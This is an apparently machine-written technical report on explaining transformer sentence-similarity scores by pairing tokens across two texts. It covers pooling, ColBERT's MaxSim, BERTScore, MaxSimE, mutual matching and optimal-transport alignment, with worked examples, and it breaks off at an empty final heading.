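# Explaining sentence similarity in transformer models by matching tokens across two texts

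## How does a transformer turn two sentences into one similarity score?

A text embedding model is a neural network that converts text into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. Comparing the vectors of two texts gives a similarity score. Search engines use these scores to rank documents against a query, and chatbots use them to fetch relevant passages before answering. Most current embedding models are transformers, the type of network also used in large language models.

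The score is a single number, such as 0.82, that doesn't show which parts of the two texts made it high or low. One popular remedy is to pair words across the texts, such as "bank" in one sentence with "branch" in the other. Whether these pairs explain the score depends on how the model computes it.

### From words to token vectors

The model first splits each sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. "The bank closed early." becomes five tokens and "The branch shut at noon." becomes six, because every word in them is common enough to be its own token and the full stop is also a token. A rarer word such as "overdraft" may be split into two or more. Many models then add special tokens that don't stand for any word. BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018, and the models descended from it add [CLS] at the start and [SEP] at the end, so the two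 sentences go in as seven and eight tokens.

A transformer first looks up a starting vector for each token in a table. At this stage "bank" has the same vector whether the text is about money or rivers. The transformer's layers then make each vector depend on its context through attention, which *LMK > CLS* (Doshi, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) describes in its usual form. Each layer multiplies a token's current vector by three learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value vector. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key (the sum of the products of their matching entries) determines how much of the second token's value goes into the first token's new vector. Every layer updates every token's vector this way.

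After the last layer, each token has a vector, called a token vector or contextualised embedding, that reflects the text around it. "Bank" has a different vector beside "closed early" than beside "muddy and steep". EmbeddingGemma 2, a small open model from Google, has 24 layers and produces token vectors of 512 numbers each (Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues, *EmbeddingGemma 2*, 2026).

Models differ in which tokens can influence which. In an encoder such as BERT, attention runs in both directions, so each token's vector depends on the whole text. A decoder, the type of model that generates text in chatbots, normally has causal attention, meaning each token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it. With causal attention, the opening "The" gets the same vector in both example sentences because nothing comes before it, while the last token's vector depends on the whole sentence.

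### From token vectors to one number

The model now holds seven vectors for one sentence and eight for the other, and it needs one for each. The step that gets it there is pooling. Write h₁, h₂, …, hₙ for the token vectors of a text and p for the pooled vector. Three methods are common:

- Mean pooling averages them: p = (h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ) / n.
- [CLS] pooling keeps the vector of the opening marker and drops the rest: p = h₁, where the first token is [CLS].
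- Last-token pooling keeps the final vector: p = hₙ. This suits causal models, where only the last token has the whole text behind it.

Each of these pooling methods loses some information. Mean pooling gives a full stop the same weight as "bank", and Doshi and colleagues argue that this dilutes the few tokens that carry the point of a short text. [CLS] pooling lets the model learn what to collect, but they found that in long documents [CLS] attended mostly to the opening tokens. Training on longer texts reduced this bias but did not remove it. The best method can also depend on the kind of content being detected. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) tested ways of detecting environmental, social and governance content in text. It found that last-token pooling worked best for environmental content, while max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each position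 of the vector, worked best for social and governance content.

Some models process the pooled vector further. EmbeddingGemma 2 averages its token vectors, multiplies the average by another learned matrix that expands it from 512 numbers to 768, and scales the result to length 1. The average includes the start and end markers and any task description the developer puts before the text, so tokens that no user typed also affect the final vector.

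What remains is to compare the two pooled vectors, p for the first text and q for the second. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

cos(p, q) = (p · q) / (‖p‖ ‖q‖)

Here p · q is the dot product and ‖p‖ is the length of p. The cosine lies between −1 and 1. For example, if p = (3, 4) and q = (4, 3), the dot product is 12 + 12 = 24, both lengths are 5, and the cosine is 24/25 = 0.96. Doubling every number in p would not change the cosine, because it depends only on the vectors' directions. The documentation of Sentence Transformers, a Python library for embedding models, also lists the plain dot product and two distance measures as options.

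A cosine of 0.8 can indicate close similarity in one model but be unremarkable in another, and it is not a probability. Schechter Vera and colleagues added small penalties to their training so that a fixed threshold would work on the absolute scores.

### One vector per text or one per token

A single-vector model pools each text into one vector and compares the two vectors. A late-interaction model skips the pooling and keeps all the token vectors. ColBERT, which Omar Khattab and Matei Zaharia introduced in 2020, finds the most similar document token for each query token and adds up these similarities. The sum is called MaxSim. In an example from Sentence Transformers' *Pretrained Models*, the question "What is the capital of France?" becomes 10 vectors of 128 numbers, and a one-sentence answer becomes 9. The interaction is "late" because the model encodes each text separately and compares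 them only afterwards. A cross-encoder processes both texts together. *MoganColBERT-TR* (2026) treats cross-encoders as the upper limit for quality, but they are too slow to run over a whole collection. Late interaction is a compromise between single-vector models and cross-encoders.

The extra vectors can improve search, especially in long documents. *DenseOn with the LateOn* (2026) compares a single-vector and a late-interaction model from the same project on long-document search in 13 languages. The late-interaction model scored 77.9 out of 100 on a standard measure of ranking quality, and the single-vector model scored 51.6. However, another late-interaction model in the same comparison scored 55.5, slightly below the best single-vector model at 56.7. Jääsaari, Hyvönen and Roos (2026), in *LEMUR*, name slow search as the main drawback of late interaction. The extra vectors also take up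 more storage. When Luo, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Final Embedding*, stored the token vectors of one small model alongside its pooled ones, the uncompressed index became 69 times larger.

Single-vector models remain the default in 2026. Some are encoders trained for the purpose, such as Sentence-BERT (2019), and others are adapted from existing large language models, which are decoders. The adapted decoders often score higher. Okada, Sugimoto and colleagues (2026) investigated why in *What Makes Decoder-Based Sentence Embeddings Strong?*, training encoders and decoders of equal size on equal data. In English, at one billion parameters, the encoder averaged 54.8 on a set of embedding tasks and the decoder 52.9. A decoder already pre-trained on some 10 trillion tokens reached 57.6. So the advantage seems to come mostly from the earlier training and hardly from the decoder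 design.

There is no standard pooling method either. Of the eight recent models that Luo and colleagues used, four take the last token (three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3-Embedding and one model from Jina) and four take the mean (three Llama-based models from Nvidia and the first EmbeddingGemma). *Gemini Embedding 2* (2026) reports that Google's larger model also takes the mean. *The Case Against Generation for Retrieval* (2026) describes last-token pooling as common for adapted decoders and reports that it beat the mean in its own tests. [CLS] pooling is now used mainly in encoders. Late interaction is getting easier to use, as Hugging Face's *Multi-Vector (Late Interaction) Embedding Models with Sentence Transformers* (2026) announced in August that the library now supports such models directly.

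### Why the score is hard to explain

A similarity score has two input texts, and the effect of a word in one depends on what is in the other. The more familiar problem is explaining a classifier, such as a spam filter, which takes one email and returns one label. An explanation can then be a list of the email's words with a weight for each, showing, for example, that "prize" made the spam label more likely and "invoice" made it less likely.

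The numerator of the cosine formula is the sum p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + …, where p₁ is the first number in p, and so on. If a number in p is large but its counterpart in q is zero, their product is zero. If the counterpart has the opposite sign, the product is negative and lowers the score. A word's importance therefore depends on the other sentence. For example, "closed" may raise the score of "The bank closed early" against "The branch shut at noon" and lower it against "The bank opens late on Thursdays".

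If we hold the second sentence fixed and treat the model as a classifier of the first, we get a list of weights that is valid only for that second sentence. If deleting "bank" lowers the score, the weights don't show whether "bank" mattered because of "branch", "shut", or the second sentence as a whole. In *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation*, a survey from the EMNLP conference, Opitz, Möller and colleagues (2025) conclude that methods that weigh features one at a time are not enough for similarity models, and that an attribution has to weigh pairs of features, one from each text.

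### Three families of explanation

The survey sorts the existing methods into three families.

**Shaping the embedding space** means building the vector so that its parts have meanings people can name. S3BERT, by Juri Opitz and Anette Frank, trains separate parts of the vector to track aspects such as negation, number or who did what to whom. It gives "Two men are singing" and "Three men are singing" a similarity of 0.76, and the breakdown shows that the shared concepts raise the score and the different quantity lowers it. Such methods usually need new training, and someone has to choose the aspects in advance.

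**Matching sets of vectors** pairs vectors from one text with vectors from the other, usually the last-layer token vectors. ColBERT does this, as does BERTScore, a measure for judging machine translations. The pairs take little compute to find and are easy to display, but Opitz and colleagues warn that last-layer vectors are "no longer bound to the input tokens" at their positions. The vector at "bank" also contains a good deal of information from "closed" and "early", so a line drawn from "bank" to "branch" can mislead readers who think it connects only those two words.

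**Attributing the score to the inputs** works backwards from the score through the layers and assigns each pair of input tokens a number, called a token-pair attribution. It works without retraining on any model whose computations have derivatives. By the survey's estimate, it takes two backward passes through the network for every number in the embedding, or 1,536 passes per pair of texts for a 768-number embedding.

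The rest of this report focuses on matching token vectors, to which attribution is the main alternative. Both approaches are still new. *Similar, but why?* (Opitz, Michail and colleagues, 2026), a recent follow-up to the survey by the same team, presents software for explaining text similarity.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computed, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to people. A faithful explanation may look absurd, for instance if the model relies on full stops. A plausible but unfaithful explanation is more dangerous because people are less likely to question it. According to Opitz and colleagues, no method in any of the three families is guaranteed to be faithful.

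With Qwen3-Embedding, an explanation of a similarity score can be plausible without being faithful to how the model computed it. *Qwen3 Embedding* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a model with causal attention that adds an end-of-text marker to the input and uses the marker's last-layer vector as the embedding. Suppose a developer runs the two example sentences through it, pairs each word with the word in the other sentence whose last-layer vector is closest, and gets bank–branch, closed–shut and early–noon. Almost anyone would accept these pairs as the reason for a high score, but the score is computed from the two marker vectors, not from the last-layer word vectors.

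But the score uses none of those word vectors. The marker's last-layer vector draws on the other tokens' vectors from the previous layer, so the developer could set every last-layer word vector to zero without changing the score. The list would also contain the pair "The" and "The" with a cosine of 1, however the two sentences continued, because under causal attention the first word's vector doesn't depend on the words after it.

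The words do affect the score through the earlier layers, and "bank" and "branch" may well drive it, but the list isn't evidence that they do. The unused word vectors still carry usable information about which texts belong together. Luo and colleagues took the last-layer word vectors of the four-billion-parameter Qwen3-Embedding and ranked search results by MaxSim instead of by the model's own score. Averaged over eight benchmarks, recall in the top ten results rose from 62.5% to 67.8%, while on a set of financial reports it fell from 57.9% to 49.2%. Differences this large, in both directions, indicate that MaxSim is a different computation from the one behind the model's own score.

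## How are best-matching tokens found and shown as an explanation?

A token's best match is the token in the other text whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to its own. Finding the best match for each token of one text gives the pairs bank–branch, closed–shut and early–noon. A person could do this by hand once the token vectors exist.

### From two texts to a list of pairs

A program that produces such a list works in five steps.

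1. It runs each text through the transformer separately and keeps all the token vectors.
2. It decides which tokens take part. Special tokens such as [CLS] and [SEP] have vectors like any other token, so they turn up in the pairs unless the program removes them. Some programs remove punctuation too. The removal happens after encoding, so a removed token has already influenced the vectors of its neighbours.
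3. It computes the cosine similarity of every token in the first text with every token in the second. This gives the similarity matrix, with a row for each token of the first text and a column for each token of the second.
4. It finds the largest number in each row. The column of that number is the row token's best match.
5. It sorts the pairs from most to least similar and displays them, either as a list or as a heatmap, which is the matrix with each cell coloured by its value.

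Adding up the row maxima gives MaxSim:

MaxSim(A, B) = Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(aᵢ, bⱼ)

Here aᵢ is the vector of the i-th token of text A, and bⱼ is the vector of the j-th token of text B. The sum has one term for each token of A, and each term belongs to exactly one pair. So if a model uses MaxSim as its score, the full list of pairs is a complete breakdown of that score.

### A worked example

Suppose text A is "cats sleep" and text B is "kittens doze quietly", and a model gives their tokens these made-up vectors of two numbers each:

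- cats (1, 0)
- sleep (0, 1)
- kittens (0.8, 0.6)
- doze (0.6, 0.8)
- quietly (−0.8, 0.6)

All five vectors have length 1, so the cosine of any two is just their dot product. For "cats" and "kittens" it is 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6 = 0.8. The whole matrix is:

| | kittens | doze | quietly |
|---|---|---|---|
| **cats** | 0.8 | 0.6 | −0.8 |
| **sleep** | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Starting from A, we read along the rows. "Cats" matches "kittens" at 0.8 and "sleep" matches "doze" at 0.8, so MaxSim(A, B) is 1.6. Starting from B, we read down the columns. "Kittens" and "doze" have the same matches as before, but we now also have to match "quietly". Its similarity is −0.8 to "cats" and 0.6 to "sleep", so it matches "sleep", and MaxSim(B, A) is 0.8 + 0.8 + 0.6 = 2.2.

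MaxSim is therefore asymmetric, though part of the difference between the two sums arises only because B has more tokens. Dividing each sum by its number of terms gives 0.8 from A and about 0.73 from B. The remaining gap comes from "quietly", which has no real counterpart in A. A list of matches from A's side alone shows two good pairs and no sign that B contains anything else. Search engines usually match from the query's side, which suits checking whether a document covers what the user asked for. Judging whether two sentences mean the same thing requires matching in both directions.

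The pair quietly–sleep also shows that the rule matches every token, even when the best match is poor. "Quietly" is matched with "sleep" only because the one alternative was worse. Two tokens can share a partner too, as "doze" and "quietly" do here. Other pairing rules forbid sharing, or keep a pair only if each token is the other's best match.

### From WordNet to BERTScore

The rule predates transformers. In *Measuring the Semantic Similarity of Texts*, Corley and Mihalcea (2005) paired each noun or verb in one text with the most similar noun or verb in the other, and called the pair's similarity "maxSim". They measured similarity mostly with WordNet, a hand-built database that organizes English words by meaning. When a word had several meanings, they used the one that gave the highest similarity, regardless of context.

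Corley and Mihalcea also gave rare words more weight, using inverse document frequency (idf), which is high for words found in few documents. One example compares two sentences about jurors filling out a questionnaire. The method matched "jurors" with "jurors" at 1.00, "fill" with "complete" at 0.86 and "courtroom" with "jurors" at 0.30, among other pairs. "Out" and "40" have no partner, which the method allowed. "Courtroom" has an idf of 5.23 and "were" only 0.09, so a match for "courtroom" counts almost sixty times as much. The similarity was 0.6702 from the first sentence and 0.7202 from the second, and they averaged the two.

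Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, applied the same greedy matching to token vectors from BERT and similar models. They wanted to grade machine translations and image captions by comparing each output, the candidate, with a reference that a person had written. With x for the reference's token vectors and y for the candidate's, all scaled to length 1, the formulas are:

- Recall: R = (1/|x|) Σᵢ maxⱼ xᵢ · yⱼ
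- Precision: P = (1/|y|) Σⱼ maxᵢ xᵢ · yⱼ
- F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

|x| and |y| are the numbers of tokens. Recall starts from the reference and falls when the candidate has left something out. Precision starts from the candidate and falls when it has added something. If "cats sleep" is the reference and "kittens doze quietly" the candidate, recall is 0.8, precision is 0.73 and F1 is about 0.77.

The direction can matter a great deal on real data. To test BERTScore, Zhang and colleagues measured how well its scores for whole translation systems correlated with human ratings. For German to English, with 16 systems, precision and recall both correlated almost perfectly (0.998 and 0.997). For Turkish to English, with only five systems, precision correlated at 0.791 and recall at 0.054, while F1 correlated at 0.499 without idf weights and 0.826 with them. One odd system could have caused much of the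 gap between precision and recall, but both are computed from the same similarity matrices, read in different directions.

Two other choices in BERTScore bear on how to read a list of pairs. The vectors don't have to come from the last layer: for each model, the team picked the layer that worked best on an earlier set of translations. They also found that scores occupied only a small part of the range from −1 to 1, which made them hard to read. Their remedy was to score a million pairs of random sentences, take the average b as a baseline, and rescale:

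rescaled R = (R − b) / (1 − b)

With a baseline of 0.8, for instance, a raw score of 0.9 becomes 0.5. Rescaling doesn't change the order of the scores, but it gives a reader some idea of whether 0.9 is high.

### ColBERT makes the rule the score

The models behind BERTScore had no training in matching tokens across texts. Khattab and Zaharia (2020), in *ColBERT*, used the sum of best matches as the relevance score of a search system and trained BERT through it. Each training example has a query q, a relevant passage d⁺ and an irrelevant passage d⁻. With S for the MaxSim score, training minimises:

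L = −log( exp S(q, d⁺) / (exp S(q, d⁺) + exp S(q, d⁻)) )

The loss is small when the relevant passage scores well above the irrelevant one. The matching step has no parameters, so training can lower the loss only by changing the token vectors. Training has to bring query tokens closer to their best matches in relevant passages and move them away from their best matches in irrelevant ones. Only the largest entry in each row enters the sum, so each training step directly affects only the best-matching pairs.

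ColBERT scores passages using only token pairs, but on a large collection of real Bing queries it ranked them nearly as well as a standard BERT cross-encoder, which reads both texts together. ColBERT scored 34.9 and the cross-encoder, trained with the same loss, scored 36.0 on a measure that rewards placing a relevant passage near the top of the first ten results. ColBERT reordered a thousand passages in 61 milliseconds, while the cross-encoder took 10,700 milliseconds.

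Khattab and Zaharia also tried replacing the maximum with the average similarity, and search quality fell. This is probably because most tokens in a long passage have little to do with any one query word, so they lower the average even when one token matches well. With the toy vectors, adding "quietly" to text B lowers the average similarity of "cats" to B's tokens from 0.7 to 0.2, while the maximum stays at 0.8.

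Several other design choices in ColBERT affect what a list of its matched pairs can show. The model marks each text as a query, [Q], or a document, [D], so the same sentence gets different vectors in the two roles. It drops punctuation from documents but not from queries. It also pads short queries to 32 tokens with copies of BERT's [mask] token. Khattab and Zaharia meant this padding to let the model add useful terms to the query or change the weight of existing ones, and search got noticeably worse without it.

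The padding vectors also have best matches, and these count towards the score. Hugging Face's example question, "Which planet is known as the Red Planet?", has nine tokens, counting the question mark. ColBERTv2, the successor to ColBERT, also pads every query to 32 tokens, so a list that shows matches only for the question's own tokens covers nine of the 32 terms in the sum. Every pair listed would be part of the score, but more than two-thirds of the terms would be missing.

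### A real set of matches

If the similarity of two tokens were 1 when they are identical and 0 otherwise, MaxSim would count how many query tokens also occur in the document. Dang and Chen (2025), in *A Model and Package for German ColBERT*, therefore describe it as a soft extension of keyword matching. Different words can also match closely. In another example from Hugging Face, a recent late-interaction model compares the query "Where do penguins live?" with the sentence "Penguins inhabit Antarctica." and matches "live" with "inhabit" at 0.94.

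Dang and Chen print the two closest document tokens for every token of a short query, with special tokens and punctuation left in. The query is "Was ist die Hauptstadt von Frankreich?" ("What is the capital of France?") and the top result is "Paris ist die Hauptstadt von Frankreich."

| Query token | Best match | Similarity | Runner-up | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [CLS] | full stop | 0.9520 | von | 0.9514 |
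| Was | full stop | 0.9568 | von | 0.9556 |
| ist | full stop | 0.9563 | die | 0.9547 |
| die | die | 0.9604 | full stop | 0.9480 |
| Hauptstadt | Hauptstadt | 0.9642 | die | 0.9090 |
| von | von | 0.9755 | full stop | 0.9371 |
| Frankreich | Frankreich | 0.9682 | von | 0.9101 |
| ? | full stop | 0.9594 | von | 0.9586 |
| [SEP] | [SEP] | 0.9471 | full stop | 0.8611 |

The nine best matches add up to the document's score of 8.6399. Since this model ranks by MaxSim, the table accurately shows where the score came from, but some of the matches are odd. Four of the nine query tokens match the full stop, and those four pairs supply 44% of the score. "Ist" is one of these four tokens, although the document also contains "ist". "Paris", the answer to the question, isn't the best or second-best match for any query token.

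Sorting the token pairs by similarity doesn't help much. The von–von pair has the highest similarity, so a list in descending order would put "von" ("of") above "France" and "capital". All nine values lie between 0.947 and 0.976, so their order means little. Corley and Mihalcea's idf weights would move "von" down the list, but plain MaxSim has no weights.

If we drop the two special tokens and, as the original ColBERT does, the document's full stop, the explanation changes for three of the seven remaining query tokens: "Was" and the question mark now match "von", and "ist" matches "die". The sum over those seven tokens barely changes, from 6.7408 to 6.7372.

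The runner-up column shows which pairs are fragile. "Hauptstadt" beats its runner-up by 0.055 and "Frankreich" by 0.058, but the margin for "Was" is only 0.0012. A list of best matches alone doesn't show this difference. Printing the margin beside each pair would require no new similarity scores, since the similarity matrix already contains them.

High similarities also occur when the document doesn't answer the question. Hugging Face used a late-interaction model called LateOn to compare four sentences with the Red Planet question. The average best-match similarity was 0.926 for the correct sentence, about Mars, and 0.900 for a sentence about Venus that doesn't mention the Red Planet. The model matches every query token with the most similar token in the document, so even an irrelevant document gets a high score.

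### MaxSimE

ColBERT produces token pairs as a by-product of scoring documents. *MaxSimE* (Brito and Iser, 2023) uses the same matching rule to explain language models that measure similarity. It compares token vectors by cosine similarity, matches each query token with the most similar token in a retrieved document, and presents the pairs as the explanation.

Brito and Iser argue that models such as BERT are black boxes, which limits their use in search. The usual remedy is a post-hoc method, which explains a finished model from the outside. They argue that such a method is hard to trust in critical settings because it may not reflect what the model did. ColBERT is explainable by design, and their method, MaxSimE, borrows its matching step. They applied MaxSimE to ranked documents from LoTTe, a search benchmark built largely from question-and-answer forums, and report that the matched token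 pairs make search results easier to interpret.

The MaxSimE paper claims only that the method can produce faithful explanations "under certain conditions". By the formula, it is sufficient that the model itself scores with MaxSim and that the list includes every token that enters the sum, because the similarities of the listed pairs then add up to the model's score. The German example meets this condition, but a single-vector model doesn't, and how closely the pairs agree with its score depends on how it pools its token vectors.

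The LoTTe result concerns how easy the explanations are to interpret, so it can't show whether they are faithful. The German table is a faithful explanation, but few readers would find it helpful.

Eduardo Brito also used the technique outside search. Brito's dissertation, *Explainable Resource-Aware Representation Learning via Semantic Similarity* (Brito Chacón, 2023), proposes a text classifier that relies on similarity between texts and explains that similarity with best-matching tokens. After fine-tuning, the classifier is nearly as accurate as purely neural models. The work is aimed at fields such as finance and healthcare, where strict data protection rules make black-box models hard to use.

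### Software

Brito and Iser first released code for reproducing their experiments and warned that anyone adapting it might have to restructure it. They have since turned it into an installable Python package that works with token vectors from any transformer. The core package takes two arrays of vectors and two lists of tokens. It runs without a graphics processor because it does no encoding itself.

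By default the package removes special tokens. It returns the similarity matrix, the sorted pairs, their sum, and the set of document tokens that at least one query token matched. A developer can use that set to find the document tokens that nothing matched. With special tokens removed, the unmatched tokens in the German example would be "Paris" and "ist". The package draws either a heatmap with the best matches highlighted or a bar chart of the top pairs. The heatmap is better for spotting near ties because it shows the runners-up in the same row.

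Brito and Iser's documentation gives a banking example in which the query is "What is the CET1 ratio?" and the document is "The Common Equity Tier 1 ratio stands at 13.9%." CET1 stands for "Common Equity Tier 1", so a good explanation would link one term to four words. The rule can't do that because it gives each query token only one partner. If the model splits "CET1" into pieces, each piece gets its own partner, but the output is still a set of separate token pairs, and the reader has to put the phrase together. The example also uses a single-vector model, so the total that the package reports is not the model's own similarity score.

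Developers can also build the pairs with Sentence Transformers, which has included MaxSim since version 6.0. According to the Sentence Transformers reference page *similarity*, `maxsim` compares every query with every document, `maxsim_pairwise` scores corresponding pairs of texts, and `mean_maxsim` divides the score by the number of query tokens so that long and short queries are comparable. Optional masks exclude chosen query tokens from the sum or chosen document tokens from the maximum. All three functions return only scores. To get the token pairs, a developer can pass the two sets of token vectors to `cos_sim` and find the largest entry in each row of the similarity matrix it returns.

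With a late-interaction model, the developer also has to encode the query as a query and the document as a document, because the markers, length limits and ignored tokens differ between the two. The length limit can remove part of the text without warning. LateOn cuts documents off at 300 tokens by default. When Hugging Face gave it a 662-token passage, it returned 273 vectors, so more than half of the passage could not appear in any pair or affect the score.

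## What other ways are there to pair and weight the tokens?

A list of best matches has two faults as an explanation, both visible in the German example. Several tokens can share a partner, as four did with the full stop, and a match between unimportant words, such as von–von ("of"–"of"), counts as much as any other. A different pairing rule can limit the sharing, and weights can make unimportant matches count less.

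### Mutual best matches

The simplest way to prevent sharing is to keep a pair only if each token is the other's best match. If Sᵢⱼ is the cosine similarity of token i in text A and token j in text B, the rule keeps the pair (i, j) when both of these hold:

- j = argmaxₗ Sᵢₗ (no token of B is closer to i than j is)
- i = argmaxₖ Sₖⱼ (no token of A is closer to j than i is)

In "cats sleep" and "kittens doze quietly", "cats" and "kittens" are each other's best match, and so are "sleep" and "doze". The best match of "quietly" is "sleep", but the best match of "sleep" is "doze", so "quietly" is left unpaired. The list of pairs is the same whichever text we start from.

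Mutual matching also removes some good pairs. If one text contains both "car" and "automobile" and the other has only "vehicle", at most one of the two words can be paired with "vehicle". In *SimAlign*, Jalili Sabet, Dufter and colleagues (2020) used mutual matching to align the words of a sentence with those of its translation, and found that it gave only a few pairs for many sentences. They propose two alternatives.

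**Itermax** runs the mutual rule more than once. After the first round, if two tokens both have partners, it sets their similarity to zero. If only one does, it multiplies their similarity by a discount factor between 0 and 1. Then it applies the rule again. This lets a token have several partners, but it also brings back weak pairs. In the toy example, the second round pairs "quietly" with "sleep", whatever the discount factor, because the similarity of "sleep" to "kittens" and "doze" is now zero.

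**Match** pairs tokens one-to-one so that the total similarity is as high as possible. It may give up one good pair to make two others better, whereas mutual matching selects each pair independently. Every token of the shorter text gets a partner, even if the two are not very similar.

Jalili Sabet and colleagues also use a filter for words with no counterpart. It removes a pair if both words are about equally similar to every word in the other sentence. They measure this with entropy, which is highest when the similarities are all the same. The filter is meant for near ties like those in the German table.

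### Optimal transport

Mutual matching either keeps a pair or drops it. Optimal transport allows a token to divide itself among several partners. The problem dates from the eighteenth century and concerns moving piles of earth into holes with as little work as possible. For texts, each token of A holds a fixed amount of mass, each token of B has room for a fixed amount, and moving mass between two tokens costs more the less similar they are. With Tᵢⱼ for the mass that goes from token i to token j and Cᵢⱼ for the cost per unit, the problem is:

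minimise Σᵢⱼ Tᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ

subject to Σⱼ Tᵢⱼ = aᵢ for every i, Σᵢ Tᵢⱼ = bⱼ for every j, and Tᵢⱼ ≥ 0

Here aᵢ and bⱼ are the token masses, which add up to 1 in each text. The solution T is a table of flows, and each flow above zero links a pair of tokens and gives the strength of the link. A token can receive no more than its own mass, so four words can't all send their full mass to the same full stop.

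In the toy example, suppose that all tokens within a text have equal mass. "Cats" and "sleep" then hold 1/2 each, and the three words of B have room for 1/3 each. With 1 minus the cosine as the cost, the cheapest plan is:

| | kittens | doze | quietly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **cats** | 1/3 | 1/6 | 0 | 1/2 |
| **sleep** | 0 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Multiplying each flow by its cosine and summing gives (1/3 × 0.8) + (1/6 × 0.6) + (1/6 × 0.8) + (1/3 × 0.6) = 0.70. This is lower than the average best match from either side (0.80 from A and 0.73 from B) because "quietly" must now receive a third of the mass. Taking that mass from "cats" would make the total much lower, so all of it comes from "sleep". That leaves "sleep" with only 1/6 for "doze", which has to take the rest from "cats". The plan gives sleep–quietly twice the flow of sleep–doze, so a reader who took the flows as strengths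 would think the worse pair was more important.

### Word Mover's Distance and its shortcut

In *From Word Embeddings To Document Distances*, Kusner, Sun and colleagues (2015) applied this idea to word vectors and called it Word Mover's Distance. They used word2vec, an older method that gives each word one vector regardless of context, and took the straight-line distance between two vectors as the cost. A word's mass is its share of the words in the document. They first removed stop words, such as "the" and "in", which is a crude way to reduce unimportant matches.

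One of their examples compares "The President greets the press in Chicago" with two other sentences. Removing stop words leaves four words in it, each with a mass of 0.25. Its distance to "Obama speaks to the media in Illinois" is 1.07, and its distance to "The band gave a concert in Japan" is 1.63, although neither sentence shares a content word with it. Each distance is the sum of four contributions, one for each pair of words, and Kusner and colleagues present this breakdown as a strength of the method. When they shortened the Obama sentence to "Obama speaks in Illinois", the distance rose to 1.30 because the mass of three words now had to be spread over four.

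Solving the full problem is slow. For p different words, the time grows roughly with p³ log p, so Kusner and colleagues also tried dropping one of the two sets of constraints. If each word in B can receive any amount of mass, the optimal plan sends all the mass of each word in A to its nearest word in B, which is the best-match rule again. MaxSim is therefore a transport problem without the constraint that prevents sharing. *MUVERA* (2024) lists "relaxed earth mover distance" among the names earlier work used for MaxSim.

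The shortcut never overestimates the true distance, because every plan that satisfies both sets of constraints is still allowed when one set is removed. In the toy example, the two relaxed distances are 0.20 and 0.27, and the full distance is 0.30. Kusner and colleagues used the larger relaxed distance to rule out documents that couldn't be among the nearest, and avoided up to 95% of the full computations on some datasets.

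According to *Improving Text Generation Evaluation with Batch Centering and Tempered Word Mover Distance* (2020), MoverScore applies the full word mover's distance to BERT vectors, while the best matching in BERTScore solves the relaxed version of the problem.

### Transport that leaves words out

The trouble with "quietly" comes from requiring all mass to move. Arase, Bao and Yokoi (2023), in *Unbalanced Optimal Transport for Unbalanced Word Alignment*, compared three versions of the transport problem on sentence pairs in which people had marked which words correspond and which have no counterpart.

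- Balanced transport is the problem above, in which everything moves.
- Partial transport moves only a chosen amount m. The sums over rows and columns may stay below the tokens' masses, and the total flow must equal m.
- Unbalanced transport has no hard limits. It adds a penalty to the cost that grows as the flows depart from the tokens' masses.

Partial transport solves the toy example. With m = 2/3, the optimal plan sends 1/3 from "cats" to "kittens" and 1/3 from "sleep" to "doze", and leaves "quietly" unmatched. But we chose m = 2/3 knowing that one word in three has no counterpart. With m = 1, "quietly" must be matched again.

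On the sentence pairs with the most unmatched words, where 63.8% of words had no counterpart, exact balanced transport scored an F1 of 20.6% and exact partial transport scored 89.0%. This F1 also gives credit for correctly leaving a word unpaired. On Wikipedia sentences, where 8.3% of words had no counterpart, balanced transport scored 66.5% and partial transport scored 94.5%.

Arase and colleagues recovered most of the lost accuracy with a simple change. They added an entropy term to the balanced problem, which makes it faster to solve but spreads a little mass over every pair, and then discarded all flows below a threshold. This raised the F1 of balanced transport from 20.6% to 88.8% on the first dataset and from 66.5% to 93.9% on the second. The repeated mutual matching from *SimAlign* scored 85.4% and 94.8%, so transport was clearly better only on the first dataset, where many words had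 no counterpart.

They chose the threshold and the amount m using sentence pairs that people had already aligned. Someone explaining a search result rarely has such data and would have to guess both values. The vectors also came from running both sentences through BERT together, whereas an embedding model encodes each text separately, so the scores may not carry over.

### MaxAlign and FlowAlign

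XPLAINSIM, the software that Opitz and colleagues presented in *Similar, but why?*, implements both ideas but applies them to a matrix of token-pair attributions rather than cosines between last-layer vectors. Attribution matrices tend to have many middling values and few that stand out, so Opitz and colleagues added two ways to reduce them to a short list of pairs.

**MaxAlign** is mutual best matching. It keeps a pair if each token has its highest attribution with the other.

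**FlowAlign** is optimal transport with a threshold. It converts attributions into transport costs, with higher attributions giving lower costs. It then gives every token a weight of 1, finds the plan with the lowest total cost and keeps the pairs whose flow exceeds 0.029. Opitz and colleagues used this threshold instead of the more natural zero because it worked best on the set of aligned translations they used for tuning. The threshold won't necessarily remove a forced pair. In the toy plan, for example, all four flows are at least 1/6, so FlowAlign would keep every pair.

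MaxAlign gives shorter lists and makes fewer errors when compared with human alignments, while FlowAlign finds more of the correct pairs. In one example, Opitz and colleagues compared an English sentence about a dog running after a kitten with a German version, and FlowAlign paired "dog" with "Hund" and "kitten" with "Katze". The model's score for the two sentences was 0.82, and the full attribution matrix adds up to approximately that. Both rules reduce each pair to present or absent, so the list is easier to read but no longer shows how much each pair contributed.

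### Training a model on its own pairs

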